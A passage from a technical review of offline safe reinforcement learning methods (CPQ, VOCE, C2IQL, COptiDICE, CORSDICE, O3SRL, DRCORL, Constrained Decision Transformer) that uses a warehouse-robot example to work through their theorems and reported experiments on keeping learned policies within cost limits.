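and this is enough to repair the proof. Xu and colleagues define an unfamiliar action as one for which $\pi_\beta/\nu\le\epsilon$, so its ratio $\nu/\pi_\beta$ is at least $1/\epsilon$. The first term of the series alone then raises its estimate by at least $\alpha/(2\epsilon)$, and the remaining terms can only add to that. All unfamiliar actions therefore reach the limit if

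$$\alpha\ge2\epsilon\,\max_{s,a}\,\max\big(l-Q_c(s,a),\,0\big),$$

where the outer maximum runs over the unfamiliar actions. If the cheapest of them has a true cost of 4, the limit is 10 and $\epsilon=0.05$, then $\alpha=0.6$ is enough. A slightly larger weight puts the estimate above the limit, which it needs to be, because an estimate equal to the limit still passes CPQ's check.

The later terms of the series can also raise the estimated costs of familiar actions. Take a familiar action in the hall with a true cost of 9. Suppose the policy follows it with an unfamiliar action three times in ten, and the penalty has raised that action's estimate by 6. The hall action's estimate then rises by $0.9\times0.3\times6=1.62$, to 10.62, and the action fails the check. The ordinary training error only pulls an estimate towards its Bellman target, which includes the inflated cost of the next step.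 It therefore doesn't keep the estimates of familiar actions unchanged, contrary to what Xu and colleagues expect. The excess shrinks as the policy stops choosing unfamiliar actions.

The second theorem has two parts. Under the first, the policy's estimated cost ends up at or below the limit in every recorded state. This can hold only in states where some action passes the check, and none does in the blocked aisle. The bound also applies to the estimated cost rather than the true cost. In the table version, the penalty only adds to the true value, so a bound on the estimate also bounds the true cost. A network trained on a finite log can underestimate the cost of even recorded actions, particularly when costs are sparse, and the robot's true cost can then exceed the limit even when the estimate doesn't.

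The second part bounds the gap between CPQ's estimated reward and the reward of the best safe policy that the log can support:

$$\big|V_r^*-\hat V_r\big|\le\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\epsilon}{g(\epsilon)}}\Big)\sqrt{\delta}.$$

Here $\delta$ bounds the squared fitting error of the critics, and $g(\epsilon)$ is the behaviour policy's smallest probability of visiting any state that the new policy reaches. The bound grows when the critics fit badly or the new policy enters states that the behaviour policy rarely visits. The bound is hard to use because it is so large. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of $\sqrt{\delta}$ is at least 398,000. If rewards are at most 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the bound is informative only when $\delta$ is below about $6\times10^{-8}$.

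### The original experiment

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The robots earned reward for performing the task, and the cost was the torque applied at the joints, which the researchers wanted to limit so that the motors would last longer. For each robot, they trained a safe policy with Constrained Policy Optimization under a discounted cost limit of 30, and an unsafe, high-reward policy with an algorithm that ignores cost. They then built a two-million-step log, with half the steps from each policy.

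CPQ earned more reward than the competing algorithms and stayed within the cost limit. Two of the competitors, BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian, combine a Lagrange multiplier with a method for keeping the policy close to the dataset. BEAR-Lagrangian needs one multiplier for the cost and another for the distance from the dataset, and Xu and colleagues found that the two multipliers rose in turns until the reward had little influence on training. A third competitor, Constrained Batch Policy Learning, assumes that the dataset covers the environment broadly, and it diverged on all three robots. To check whether CPQ did more than copy safe behaviour, the researchers also trained a policy to imitate the safe half of the dataset. When they changed the cost limit, CPQ adapted to the new limit using the same dataset, which a policy that imitates the safe half cannot do.

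These conditions suited the method. Half of every log came from a policy trained to meet the limit, so each log covered safe actions well. The torque cost also gave the critic a steady signal, unlike the warehouse robot's occasional collisions.

False alarms from CPQ's detector sometimes kept the cost well below the limit. To reduce them, Xu and colleagues suggest a better detector, perhaps one based on energy scores, which also measure how unusual an input is. Even with a better detector, the penalty on truly unfamiliar actions would still spread to familiar ones through the Bellman update.

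### Testing the penalty on its own

The competing algorithms differ from CPQ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much the cost penalty contributes. An experiment with a related algorithm, *VOCE* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), gives better evidence. *VOCE* also raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, and it lowers their estimated reward. Its theory again assumes that every penalised action has nonzero probability in the log.

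Guan and colleagues criticise CPQ for ending trajectories early when they exceed the limit, which makes high-reward policies harder to find. This is the effect of the zero in the reward target, which erases everything that happens after a rejected action. VOCE instead multiplies each action's probability by a factor proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier and $\eta$ sets how sharply the factor favours the best actions. It then trains the policy to match the new probabilities. Suppose the policy starts with equal chances of turns A and B, and $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=5$. Turn B, which CPQ would reject outright, keeps a probability of about 35 per cent. The expected cost is 10.1, just over the limit of 10, so the multiplier would rise a little and shift more of the probability to A.

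Guan and colleagues tested VOCE on four simulated navigation tasks, removing one of its two adjustments at a time and training each version three times. Without the higher cost estimates, the policy earned as much reward as before or more, but it exceeded the cost limit on some tasks. Without the lower reward estimates, it earned notably less reward, because overestimated values led it to choose poor actions. The first result supports CPQ's central idea, although with three runs per version it could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues had poor results when they combined raised cost estimates with a Lagrangian trade-off, but VOCE relies on the same combination, so their poor results may have come from details of CPQ.

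Guan and colleagues also varied the share of safe episodes in the log. On the two tasks they examined, rewards were highest when 70 to 90 per cent of the episodes were safe, and a log with only safe episodes could lead to higher costs. With few safe episodes, VOCE had difficulty staying within the limit on the two harder, button-pressing tasks, though its costs were still lower than those of the three comparison algorithms.

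### Learning only from recorded actions

Using a penalty means choosing which actions to penalise and by how much, and either choice can be wrong. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) warn in *V-OCBF* that CPQ's large artificial costs can distort the critic's values. Another group of methods avoids the problem by training without ever evaluating the critic on actions outside the dataset.

The simplest approach is to use the recorded next action in the Bellman update. The critic then estimates how the behaviour policy performs, including its mistakes. Tayal and colleagues point out that such a safety estimate is too pessimistic because it ignores better actions available in the same states.

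Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, instead estimate what the better recorded actions achieve. They train a second function, $V(s)$, to fit the reward values of the recorded actions under an asymmetric squared loss:

$$L_\tau(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q_r(s,a)-V(s).$$

The value that minimises this loss is called an expectile. With $\tau=0.5$ it is the average. With $\tau=0.9$, an error counts nine times as much when $V$ is too low as when it is too high, so $V$ moves up towards the value of the best recorded actions. If the log contains turns A and B equally often, with reward values of 12 and 15, $V$ is 13.5 for $\tau=0.5$, 14.7 for $\tau=0.9$ and 14.97 for $\tau=0.99$. Turn C is not in the log, so the critic's value for it does not affect $V$. The reward critic then trains on the target $r+\gamma V(s')$,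 which contains no next action.

The result depends on how often the good action appears in the log. If only one turn in ten is B, $\tau=0.9$ gives 13.5 instead of 14.7. A higher $\tau$ would compensate, but it would also give more weight to the few reward values that are too high by mistake.

Costs complicate the method because an upper expectile of the recorded costs would describe the highest-cost turns and a lower one the lowest-cost turns, and the policy that earns high reward may take neither. In C2IQL, Liu and colleagues estimate cost and reward under the same implicit policy, which is the set of weights that the reward expectile places on the recorded actions. For $\tau=0.9$ and equal numbers of A and B, the reward value of 14.7 is the weighted average $0.1\times12+0.9\times15$. The same weights give a cost of $0.1\times8+0.9\times14=13.4$, which is over the limit of 10. Pursuing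 reward alone would lead to an unsafe policy, so C2IQL also includes the constraint in the reward update. If the constraint excludes B, the corner has a reward value of 12 and a cost of 8.

The policy that drives the robot can still differ from the implicit policy, and *AlignIQL* (2024) aims to remove this mismatch. Implicit Q-learning obtains its policy by cloning recorded actions, each weighted by $\exp(\beta(Q_r-V))$, where $\beta$ is a separate setting. In the example without a constraint, the resulting policy has an expected cost at the corner of 11.4 when $\beta=0.1$ and 14.0 when $\beta=3$. The cost estimate for the implicit policy is 13.4 in both cases. If the robot's cost limit were 13.7, the second policy would appear safe based on this estimate even though it breaks the limit.

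C2IQL also takes the cost limit as an input, so one trained policy can serve several limits, whereas CPQ builds the limit into its training. Other methods are also designed to handle different limits. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, 2025) models how the distribution of states and actions varies with the limit and uses that model to regularise the critics. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) adds a wrapper, CAPS, to existing offline algorithms so that the limit can change without retraining.

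C2IQL updates its critic using only recorded actions, so Liu and colleagues' claim that it "completely" solves the problem of unfamiliar actions is fair for those updates. The finished policy, however, can still produce actions that aren't in the data. Suppose half the recorded runs pass a pallet on the left and half on the right. A policy network that outputs a single bell curve of steering commands may centre the curve between the two groups, and the robot then drives into the pallet.

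## Can a price on cost or a reweighting of the data enforce the limit?

CPQ rejects any action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit. Lagrangian methods instead put a price on cost, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and adjust it until the policy meets the limit. They aim to solve

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\max_{\pi}\;R(\pi)-\lambda\big(C(\pi)-l\big),$$

by alternately improving the policy, with $r-\lambda c$ as its reward, and updating the price:

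$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat C(\pi)-l)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size and $\hat C(\pi)$ is the policy's estimated cost.

### What the price responds to

At the robot's corner, turn A has a future reward of 12 and a cost of 8, and turn B has a reward of 15 and a cost of 14. At a price of 0.25, A is worth 10 and B is worth 11.5, so the policy takes B. B's cost is over the limit of 10, so the price rises. The policy switches to A once the price passes 0.5. At a price of 1, for example, A is worth 4 and B is worth 1. A's cost is below the limit, so the price falls again.

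Another turn, C, is missing from the log. It has a reward of 20 and a true cost of 20, but the critic estimates its cost at 5. By that estimate C is worth $20-5\lambda$, which beats A and B at every price. The estimated cost is also below the limit, so the price drops to zero while the robot runs at twice the permitted cost. Online, the program would measure the cost of 20 and raise the price, and the policy would choose A once the price passed two-thirds. Offline, the program gets no new measurements, so it can only hold the critic's estimate to the limit.

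*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) raises a second objection to Lagrangian methods, which train a policy, its critics and a multiplier at the same time, each depending on the others. Offline critics are already unstable because they learn from their own estimates for actions that aren't in the dataset, and a changing multiplier makes this worse.

### A game between a policy and a price

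Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, reduce this instability by finishing each step before starting the next. Their algorithm, Constrained Batch Policy Learning, treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the price. Each round begins with fitted Q iteration, which repeatedly fits a network to the targets

$$r-\lambda c+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

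and returns the policy that picks the best action under the final network. Fitted Q evaluation then estimates that policy's cost. It uses the same kind of regression, but its target is $c+\gamma Q_c(s',\pi(s'))$, so it follows the policy's own next action. The algorithm raises the price if this estimate is over the limit.

The result is a mixture of the policies from all rounds. At the start of each episode, the robot picks one at random and follows it to the end. This solves the problem of the price that flips between A and B, because a mixture of two-thirds A and one-third B has an expected cost of exactly 10. However, the limit holds only on average, since one run in three still costs 14.

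The guarantee requires the log to cover every state-action pair that any sequence of policies could reach. Le and colleagues divide each pair's probability under those policies by its probability in the log, and require a weighted sum of the largest ratios to be finite. Turn C has probability zero in the log, so its ratio is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Fitted Q iteration still maximizes over all actions, including C, with no penalty for actions that are rare or absent in the log. This may be why the algorithm diverged on all three robots in the original CPQ experiment.

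Even with good coverage, the theorem allows large violations. As printed, it lets the true cost exceed the limit by an amount that includes

$$\frac{2(\bar V+\omega)}{B},\qquad \bar V=\bar C+B\bar G,$$

where $B$ caps the multiplier, $\omega$ is the stopping tolerance, and $\bar C$ and $\bar G$ are the largest values of the main objective and the cost in one step. Le and colleagues describe the constraint as approximately satisfied when $B$ is large enough, but this term never falls below $2\bar G$.

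In the first experiment, an agent crossed an 8-by-8 frozen lake. Stepping into a hole had a cost of 1 and ended the episode, so no policy's cost could exceed 1, and an allowance of 2 excluded no policy. The algorithm trained on 5,000 episodes from a shortest-path policy with random mistakes added. The limit was 0.1, about three-quarters of that policy's cost. Even so, the learned policy stayed within the limit throughout and came to match an online algorithm that ignored the holes.

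The second experiment used a simulated racing car controlled from raw pixels alone. The dataset had about 94,000 steps, and there were two constraints, one on braking and one on distance from the lane centre. Early mixtures broke the braking limit, but later ones met both limits. Because the price depends entirely on fitted Q evaluation, Le and colleagues also tested that method separately on the racing car, where it estimated constraint costs much more accurately than three established methods. Both experiments had few possible actions, four on the lake and twelve in the car. Both logs also included random deviations, which helps coverage.

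### Staying close to unsafe data

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, the two Lagrangian methods from the original CPQ experiment, deal with turn C by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions. BCQ trains a generative model of those actions, draws candidates from it and picks the one with the highest critic value. BEAR limits a statistical distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones.

The conflict between staying near the log and meeting the limit, which led Xu and colleagues to design CPQ, grows with the share of unsafe runs. Suppose nine in ten recorded runs take the fast turn B. If BCQ draws ten candidates, there is a 35 per cent chance that none is the slow turn A, and then no price on cost can make the robot take it. A direct cap on the policy's distance from the log can also prevent it from meeting the limit. Any policy that takes A often enough to meet the limit has a Kullback–Leibler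 divergence from the log of at least 0.93, so a cap of 0.5 would exclude all such policies. If the log were evenly split, the minimum divergence would be 0.06.

Lee and colleagues tested this conflict on 10,000 random decision problems with 50 states and four actions each. The limit was an average cost of 0.1 per step, and they collected data with one behaviour policy that had a cost of 0.09 and another that had a cost of 0.11. On data from the safer policy, methods that stayed close to the data violated the limit less than one that relied on a model fitted to the data. On data from the other policy, which exceeded the limit by only 10%, all the comparison methods violated it severely.

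*Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the 38 benchmark tasks. BCQ-Lag stayed within the cost limit on six tasks and BEAR-Lag on 19, but nine of those 19 were driving tasks on which BEAR-Lag earned almost no reward. These scores don't separate the effect of staying close to the data from the effect of bad cost estimates.

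### Reweighting the log

COptiDICE, the algorithm of Lee and colleagues, replaces the critics with weights on the recorded steps. It starts from the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state and action:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The average cost under these shares is $(1-\gamma)C(\pi)$, so a cost limit becomes a simple limit on an average. COptiDICE searches for the shares directly:

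$$\max_{d\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}_{d}[r]-\alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d^D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{d}[c]\le(1-\gamma)\,l,$$
$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}d(\bar s,\bar a)\,T(s\mid\bar s,\bar a).$$

Here $d^D$ contains the shares in the log, $D_f$ measures the distance between the policy's shares and the log's, $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $T$ gives the transition probabilities. The last line, the flow constraint, requires the time spent in a state to match the rate at which the policy arrives there. Without it, the program could put all the weight on the robot's arrival at the bench and none on the drive there.

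The learner doesn't know $T$, but it can rewrite the problem in terms of the weight $w(s,a)=d(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$ and take every average over the log. A multiplier $\lambda$ again prices the cost, and a network $\nu(s)$ serves as the multiplier for the flow constraint. For one common choice of distance, the best weight is

$$w(s,a)=\max\Big(0,\;1+\frac{e(s,a)}{\alpha}\Big),\qquad e(s,a)=r-\lambda c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s).$$

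A step that turns out better than expected at the current price gets a weight $w$ above 1, and a very bad step gets a weight of zero. If the log contains turns A and B equally often, weighting A by 4/3 and B by 2/3 gives the corner an expected cost of 10. Turn C gets no weight because the log has no step that takes it. The final policy clones the log, with each recorded action counted $w$ times.

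The estimated cost is now the weighted average $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w\,c]$, and in a small log this average can be too low by chance. COptiDICE therefore compares an upper bound with the limit. It looks for a slightly different log that would make the cost as high as possible:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[w\,c]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,d^D)\le\epsilon,$$

with a matching flow constraint. Suppose all weights are 1 and a tenth of the steps have a cost of 1, so the plain estimate is 0.1. In their random problems, Lee and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 divided by the number of recorded episodes. With ten episodes the bound is then about 0.145, and with a thousand it is about 0.104. (The flow constraint, left out of this example, can only lower these figures.) At a limit of 0.1, the price would keep rising in both cases until the policy became more careful.

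COptiDICE's bound accounts for sampling error but assumes the weights are correct, so it can be too low if they are wrong. CoinDICE, the earlier method it builds on, recomputes the weights for each altered version of the log, and its bound becomes a valid confidence bound as the log grows. COptiDICE keeps the weights fixed to save computation and doesn't have that guarantee.

In the random problems, Lee and colleagues varied the size of the log from 10 to 2,000 episodes. When the behaviour policy broke the limit, only COptiDICE with the upper bound generally met it, with some loss of reward on the smallest logs. They then tested four simulated control tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. The logs held 1,000 or 5,000 episodes, 80 per cent of them within the limit, and each method was trained five times. COptiDICE often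 broke the limits without the upper bound. Adding the bound made violations rarer and still left the reward well above that of plain cloning. The two versions differ only in the bound, so this is good evidence that the bound helps. On the two-legged walker, the advantage remained when only half or a fifth of the episodes were safe.

### Weights that stop counting visits

COptiDICE did less well on the larger benchmark, where Kim and colleagues found that it exceeded the limit on 25 of the 38 tasks. One weakness they identify is that the original weighting can give zero weight to every action in a recorded state. Weighted cloning then learns nothing about that state, so the robot's behaviour there is arbitrary.

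Newer relatives of COptiDICE for problems without a cost limit avoid this with a semi-gradient. When they adjust $\nu(s)$, they treat the next state's value $\nu(s')$ as a fixed target, as ordinary critics do. Training becomes more stable and earns more reward on large problems. Kim and colleagues prove that it also changes what the weights mean. In every state they now satisfy

$$\sum_a w(s,a)\,\pi_D(a\mid s)=1,$$

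where $\pi_D$ is the behaviour policy. The weights still correct how often the policy takes each action once it is in a state, but no longer how often it reaches that state.

Suppose 10 per cent of the steps in the robot's log are in a crowded aisle, where the average cost is 0.5 per step whatever the robot does, and the rest are in a hall, where the cost is zero. A new policy takes a short cut and spends 40 per cent of its time in the aisle, so its true average cost is 0.2. The new weights average 1 in both places, so the aisle still counts for 10 per cent of the estimate, which stays at the log's 0.05. With a limit of 0.1, the price would fall to zero even though the policy's true cost is over the limit. A policy that avoided the aisle would get the same estimate. Kim and colleagues report that a constrained version built this way completely failed to meet the cost limit.

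Their repair, CORSDICE, keeps the semi-gradient weights for choosing actions and solves a second problem to find how often the policy visits each state. In the example, the second set of weights is 4 for the aisle and 2/3 for the hall, and weighting the data by the product of the two sets gives the correct cost of 0.2. Kim and colleagues estimated the returns of policies for three simulated robots and compared them with the measured returns. With the repair, the typical error fell from 91 to 21 on Hopper, from 88 to 26 on HalfCheetah and from 112 to 9 on Walker2d. These were errors in reward, but the same weights are used to estimate cost.

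CORSDICE had an average cost below the limit on all 38 tasks. On several tasks the average was between 94 and 99 per cent of the limit, so some of the five training runs behind each average may well have exceeded the limit. CORSDICE adjusts the price using the plain weighted estimate of cost, without COptiDICE's upper bound, so errors in the visit weights directly affect the price.

### Choosing the price with a bandit

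In every round, Constrained Batch Policy Learning trains two policies to completion and makes four evaluations. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is slow and lets evaluation errors build up. Their method, O3SRL, chooses the price from a short list, using an algorithm for multi-armed bandits (repeated choices where only the chosen option's result is seen). "Online" refers to this step-by-step choice, and the robot still doesn't act during training.

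In each round O3SRL picks a price $\lambda$ and trains an ordinary offline algorithm for a few steps on the reward

$$r-\lambda\big(c-(1-\gamma)\,l\big).$$

It then makes that price less likely if the resulting value was high, because the price player in the game tries to minimise the value. When the policy's cost is over the limit, a high price gives the lowest value, so high prices become more likely.

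Chemingui and colleagues present this as removing the need for offline policy evaluation. It removes the separate evaluation procedure, but the bandit still needs a value for the current policy, and their theory assumes that this value is right on average. With the bad estimate for turn C, the value is $20-\lambda(5-10)$, which is 20 at a price of 0 and 45 at a price of 5, so the bandit would move towards 0. With the true cost, the values are 20 and −30, and it would move towards 5. O3SRL's protection from C comes mainly from the offline algorithm inside it. In the main tests this was TD3+BC, which adds a cloning term to the policy's objective.

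On eight tasks with a strict limit of 5, the average cost was always within the limit. But each average covers three training runs, and on DroneRun, where a simulated drone must fly fast within bounds, the average cost was 0.68 times the limit with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs can't be negative, so two of the runs must have had almost no cost and the third about twice the limit.

Chemingui and colleagues also compared the bandit with fixed prices on DroneCircle, where the drone flies in a circle inside a safe zone. Rewards are on a scale set by the benchmark, and costs are multiples of the limit:

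| Price | Reward, limit 5 | Cost, limit 5 | Reward, limit 40 | Cost, limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (zero) | 0.90 | 18.18 | 0.90 | 2.27 |
| Second | 0.86 | 16.52 | 0.87 | 2.21 |
| Third | 0.55 | 2.47 | 0.82 | 1.88 |
| Fourth | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Highest | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Chosen by the bandit | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Under the strict limit, the fourth fixed price does nearly as well as the bandit. But an engineer with only a log couldn't know which price to choose, and the bandit found a good compromise without being told. Under the looser limit, the bandit also earned clearly more than any safe fixed price.

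The engineer still has to set the highest price on the list. With a maximum of 2 instead of 5, O3SRL broke the limit on five of the eight tasks, and on DroneCircle its cost was 13 times the limit. With a maximum of 10, it was safe on all eight but usually earned less reward. The right maximum depends on the scale of the rewards. Chemingui and colleagues compared the settings by running the policies in the simulator, but a warehouse owner can't safely compare them by running the policies in the warehouse.

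### Combining gradients instead of setting a price

DRCORL can work without a multiplier. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), also titled *Don't Trade Off Safety*, describes the method, which first trains a diffusion model to imitate the log. Training adds random noise to the recorded actions, and the network learns to predict that noise so that it can be removed. Unlike a single bell curve, this model can represent a log in which some runs pass a pallet on the left and others on the right.

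Generating an action this way takes at least ten steps, so DRCORL uses the diffusion model only to train a simpler policy whose actions follow a single bell curve. The model's noise predictions indicate which small change would make an action more typical of the log. The training penalty, a reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is high wherever the policy puts probability on actions that the log lacks, so it tends to push the curve to one side of the pallet rather than into the middle.

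DRCORL computes one direction of change that would raise the estimated reward, $g_r$, and one that would lower the estimated cost, $g_c$. If the estimated cost is well below the limit, it follows $g_r$, and if it is well above, it follows $g_c$. Near the limit it combines them. When they point more than 90 degrees apart, it first removes from each the part that works against the other. With $u_r$ and $u_c$ as the same two directions scaled to length 1, the policy then moves along

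$$\tfrac12\big[g_r-(g_r\cdot u_c)\,u_c\big]+\tfrac12\big[g_c-(g_c\cdot u_r)\,u_r\big],$$

which is the average of the two corrected directions. For $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_c=(-1,1)$, the corrected directions are $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$, with an average of $(0.25,0.75)$. A small step that way improves both estimates.

Both the switch and $g_c$ rely on learned cost critics. DRCORL makes the cost estimates conservative by using an upper confidence bound over several critics to judge safety, and by training the critics with a term that raises the estimated cost of the policy's own actions. Xu and colleagues rejected such a term for CPQ because it also penalises safe, in-distribution actions.

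Guo and colleagues prove a bound on the new policy's cost:

$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi_b)+\frac{(c_{\max}+\gamma\epsilon_{\text{adv}})\sqrt{2\epsilon_{\text{dist}}}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ limits the divergence between the two policies, and $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ depends on how the costs of their actions differ. They interpret it as a guarantee that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one, but the second term allows it to be worse. With $\gamma=0.99$, a largest step cost of 1 and a divergence of only 0.01, that term is at least 1,414, while no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. And if the behaviour policy itself breaks the limit, the bound can't establish that the new one meets it, however close the two are.

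In the main experiment, DRCORL kept four simulated robots with speed restrictions within a cost limit of 10, with costs between 0 and 89 per cent of that limit. It also stayed within limits of 20 and 30. The main ablations vary the cost limit and how strongly the policy is kept close to the logged data, so they don't show whether the safety comes from the combined gradients, the cautious critics or the diffusion model.

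## What can imitation and sequence models learn from unsafe episodes?

Unlike methods that use critics or data weights, imitation trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions without estimating what they lead to. The policy therefore seldom chooses anything like turn C, the full-throttle turn missing from the log. But the log also contains actions that the robot should not reproduce.

### Cloning all episodes or only the safe ones

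BC-All clones every episode and ignores the recorded rewards and costs. At the robot's corner, it copies the even split between slow turn A and fast turn B, which breaks the limit of 10. BC-Safe clones only the episodes within the limit. It takes turn A, but it discards all the good driving in runs that later went over the limit. It also gives slow safe runs the same weight as quick ones.

In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared BC-All and BC-Safe on five simulated tasks with a cost limit of 10. BC-All broke the limit on two tasks, once with a cost 2.8 times the limit. BC-Safe stayed within the limit on all five but earned less reward on each. On DroneRun it scored 33 against BC-All's 50, although BC-All was also safe there, so deleting the unsafe episodes reduced reward and wasn't needed for safety. The researchers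 also trained a policy by cloning only the episodes with costs close to the limit. On DroneRun, that policy's cost was 3.6 times the limit, far above the cost of the episodes it imitated.

For algorithms trained to maximize reward, unsafe episodes do more harm when they also earn high rewards. Liu and colleagues removed only the episodes that exceeded the cost limit and earned more than episodes right at the limit. They then trained three ordinary offline algorithms, which optimize for reward and ignore cost. For one of them, the Decision Transformer, the average cost on two tasks fell from 3.6 times the limit to 0.97 times, with no loss of reward. The other two also became safer but lost some reward. Unsafe episodes with low rewards stayed in the dataset but did little harm, because these algorithms favor behavior that earns high rewards. BC-All would still copy those episodes because it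 imitates the whole dataset.

### Asking for a return and a cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) keeps all the episodes and uses their totals as inputs. A transformer is a neural network, also used in language models, that reads a sequence and predicts what comes next.

Before training, the program labels each recorded step with the reward and cost that the episode still had ahead of it:

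$$R_t=\sum_{t'\ge t} r_{t'},\qquad C_t=\sum_{t'\ge t} c_{t'}.$$

The network reads up to ten recent steps, each with its two totals, state and action, and learns to predict the latest action. At the corner, steps with turn A have totals of 12 and 8, and steps with turn B have totals of 15 and 14, so the network learns which turn goes with which pair of totals.

When the robot runs, nobody knows the future totals, so the engineer supplies targets in their place. A target return of 12 and a target cost of 8 produce turn A. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost that the robot has just received:

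$$R_{t+1}=R_t-r_t,\qquad C_{t+1}=C_t-c_t.$$

If a robot starts with a target cost of 10 and touches three pallets, its target for the rest of the run is 7. The update therefore keeps track of past contacts, which a cost critic does not. The totals are also undiscounted, like the limit in the benchmarks. However, the robot needs sensors to measure reward and cost as it drives, a requirement that Liu and colleagues list among the method's limitations.

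Because the cost target is an input, the engineer can change the limit without retraining. When the researchers varied the target, the policy's actual cost followed it but stayed below it. For targets above the highest cost in the log, the actual cost levelled off. A simpler clone, given the state and a fixed limit, worked for limits within the log's range. Beyond that range, its cost jumped on one task and its reward dropped on others.

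CDT outputs a normal distribution over actions and samples from it. A deterministic version, which outputs one fixed action for each input, broke the limit on at least four of the five tasks, and on CarRun its cost was 17.5 times the limit. Liu and colleagues suggest that a deterministic policy repeats a mistake every time, while a random sample is sometimes a safe action. In their worked example, sampling lowers the expected cost from 10 to 5, so it reduces the damage from a bad estimate but doesn't eliminate it.

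### When the two targets conflict

An engineer may request a return of 15 at a cost of 10, a combination that no run in the example log achieves. The network could respond with turn B, which matches the return, or turn A, which respects the cost, and ordinary training does not favor turn A. A Decision Transformer with an added cost target and no other changes exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks.

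CDT therefore adds artificial examples of impossible requests. The program draws a target cost $\kappa$ at random from the range in the log, then a target return $\rho$ above the best that any recorded episode earned at that cost. It finds the recorded episode $\tau^*$ with the highest return among those that cost at most $\kappa$, and adds a copy with shifted labels:

$$\hat R_t=R^*_t+\rho-R(\tau^*),\qquad \hat C_t=C^*_t+\kappa-C(\tau^*).$$

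For the requested return of 15 and cost of 10, the best safe run takes turn A, with a total return of 12 and a total cost of 8. A copy of this run keeps the same states and actions, but every return label rises by 3 and every cost label by 2, so its totals match the request. From this copy, the network learns to respond to an impossible request with the best safe run.

Without this step, CDT's costs on the five tasks were between 1.35 and 1.89 times the limit. Adding it brought them down to between 0.45 and 0.88 times the limit and lowered the average reward score only from 85 to 83. In another test, the researchers held the target cost fixed and kept raising the target return. The policy's cost climbed past the limit only when the artificial examples were left out.

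### Why a target is only a request

The labels record what happened in an episode, which may have been luck. Suppose turn B's cost of 14 is an average: in three runs out of ten the aisle is clear and the cost is 0, and in the other seven it is 20. Some recorded fast runs will have a return of 15 and a cost of 0. An engineer who requests this combination gets turn B every time, because only fast runs achieved it. The robot's expected cost is still 14.

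Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule. With unlimited data and a perfect network, the policy for a target pair $F$ is

$$\pi(a\mid s,F)=\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(F\mid s,a)}{P(F\mid s)},$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and the probabilities describe how often recorded runs reached the targets. For turn B this gives $0.5\times0.3/0.15=1$. The formula favours actions that sometimes reached the targets and takes no account of what else those actions led to. A correct cost critic would average over the lucky and unlucky runs and return 14.

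The artificial examples can make this worse. The lucky fast run is now the best recorded run within the limit, so the program copies it for the impossible requests. To test rare cases of this kind, Liu and colleagues gave up to 2 per cent of the high-cost episodes in the DroneRun log a false low cost, and tried two remedies. Copying a random choice of episodes near the best one kept the policy's cost within the limit at every level of contamination. Removing episodes with unusual combinations of return and cost worked up to 1.5 per cent contamination but failed at 2 per cent. Neither remedy would help much at the robot's corner, because three in ten fast runs there are lucky and they don't look unusual.

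Unseen combinations of targets are the other weakness. Bai and colleagues bound the gap between the targets and the policy's average results by a constant times

$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\Big)H^2.$$

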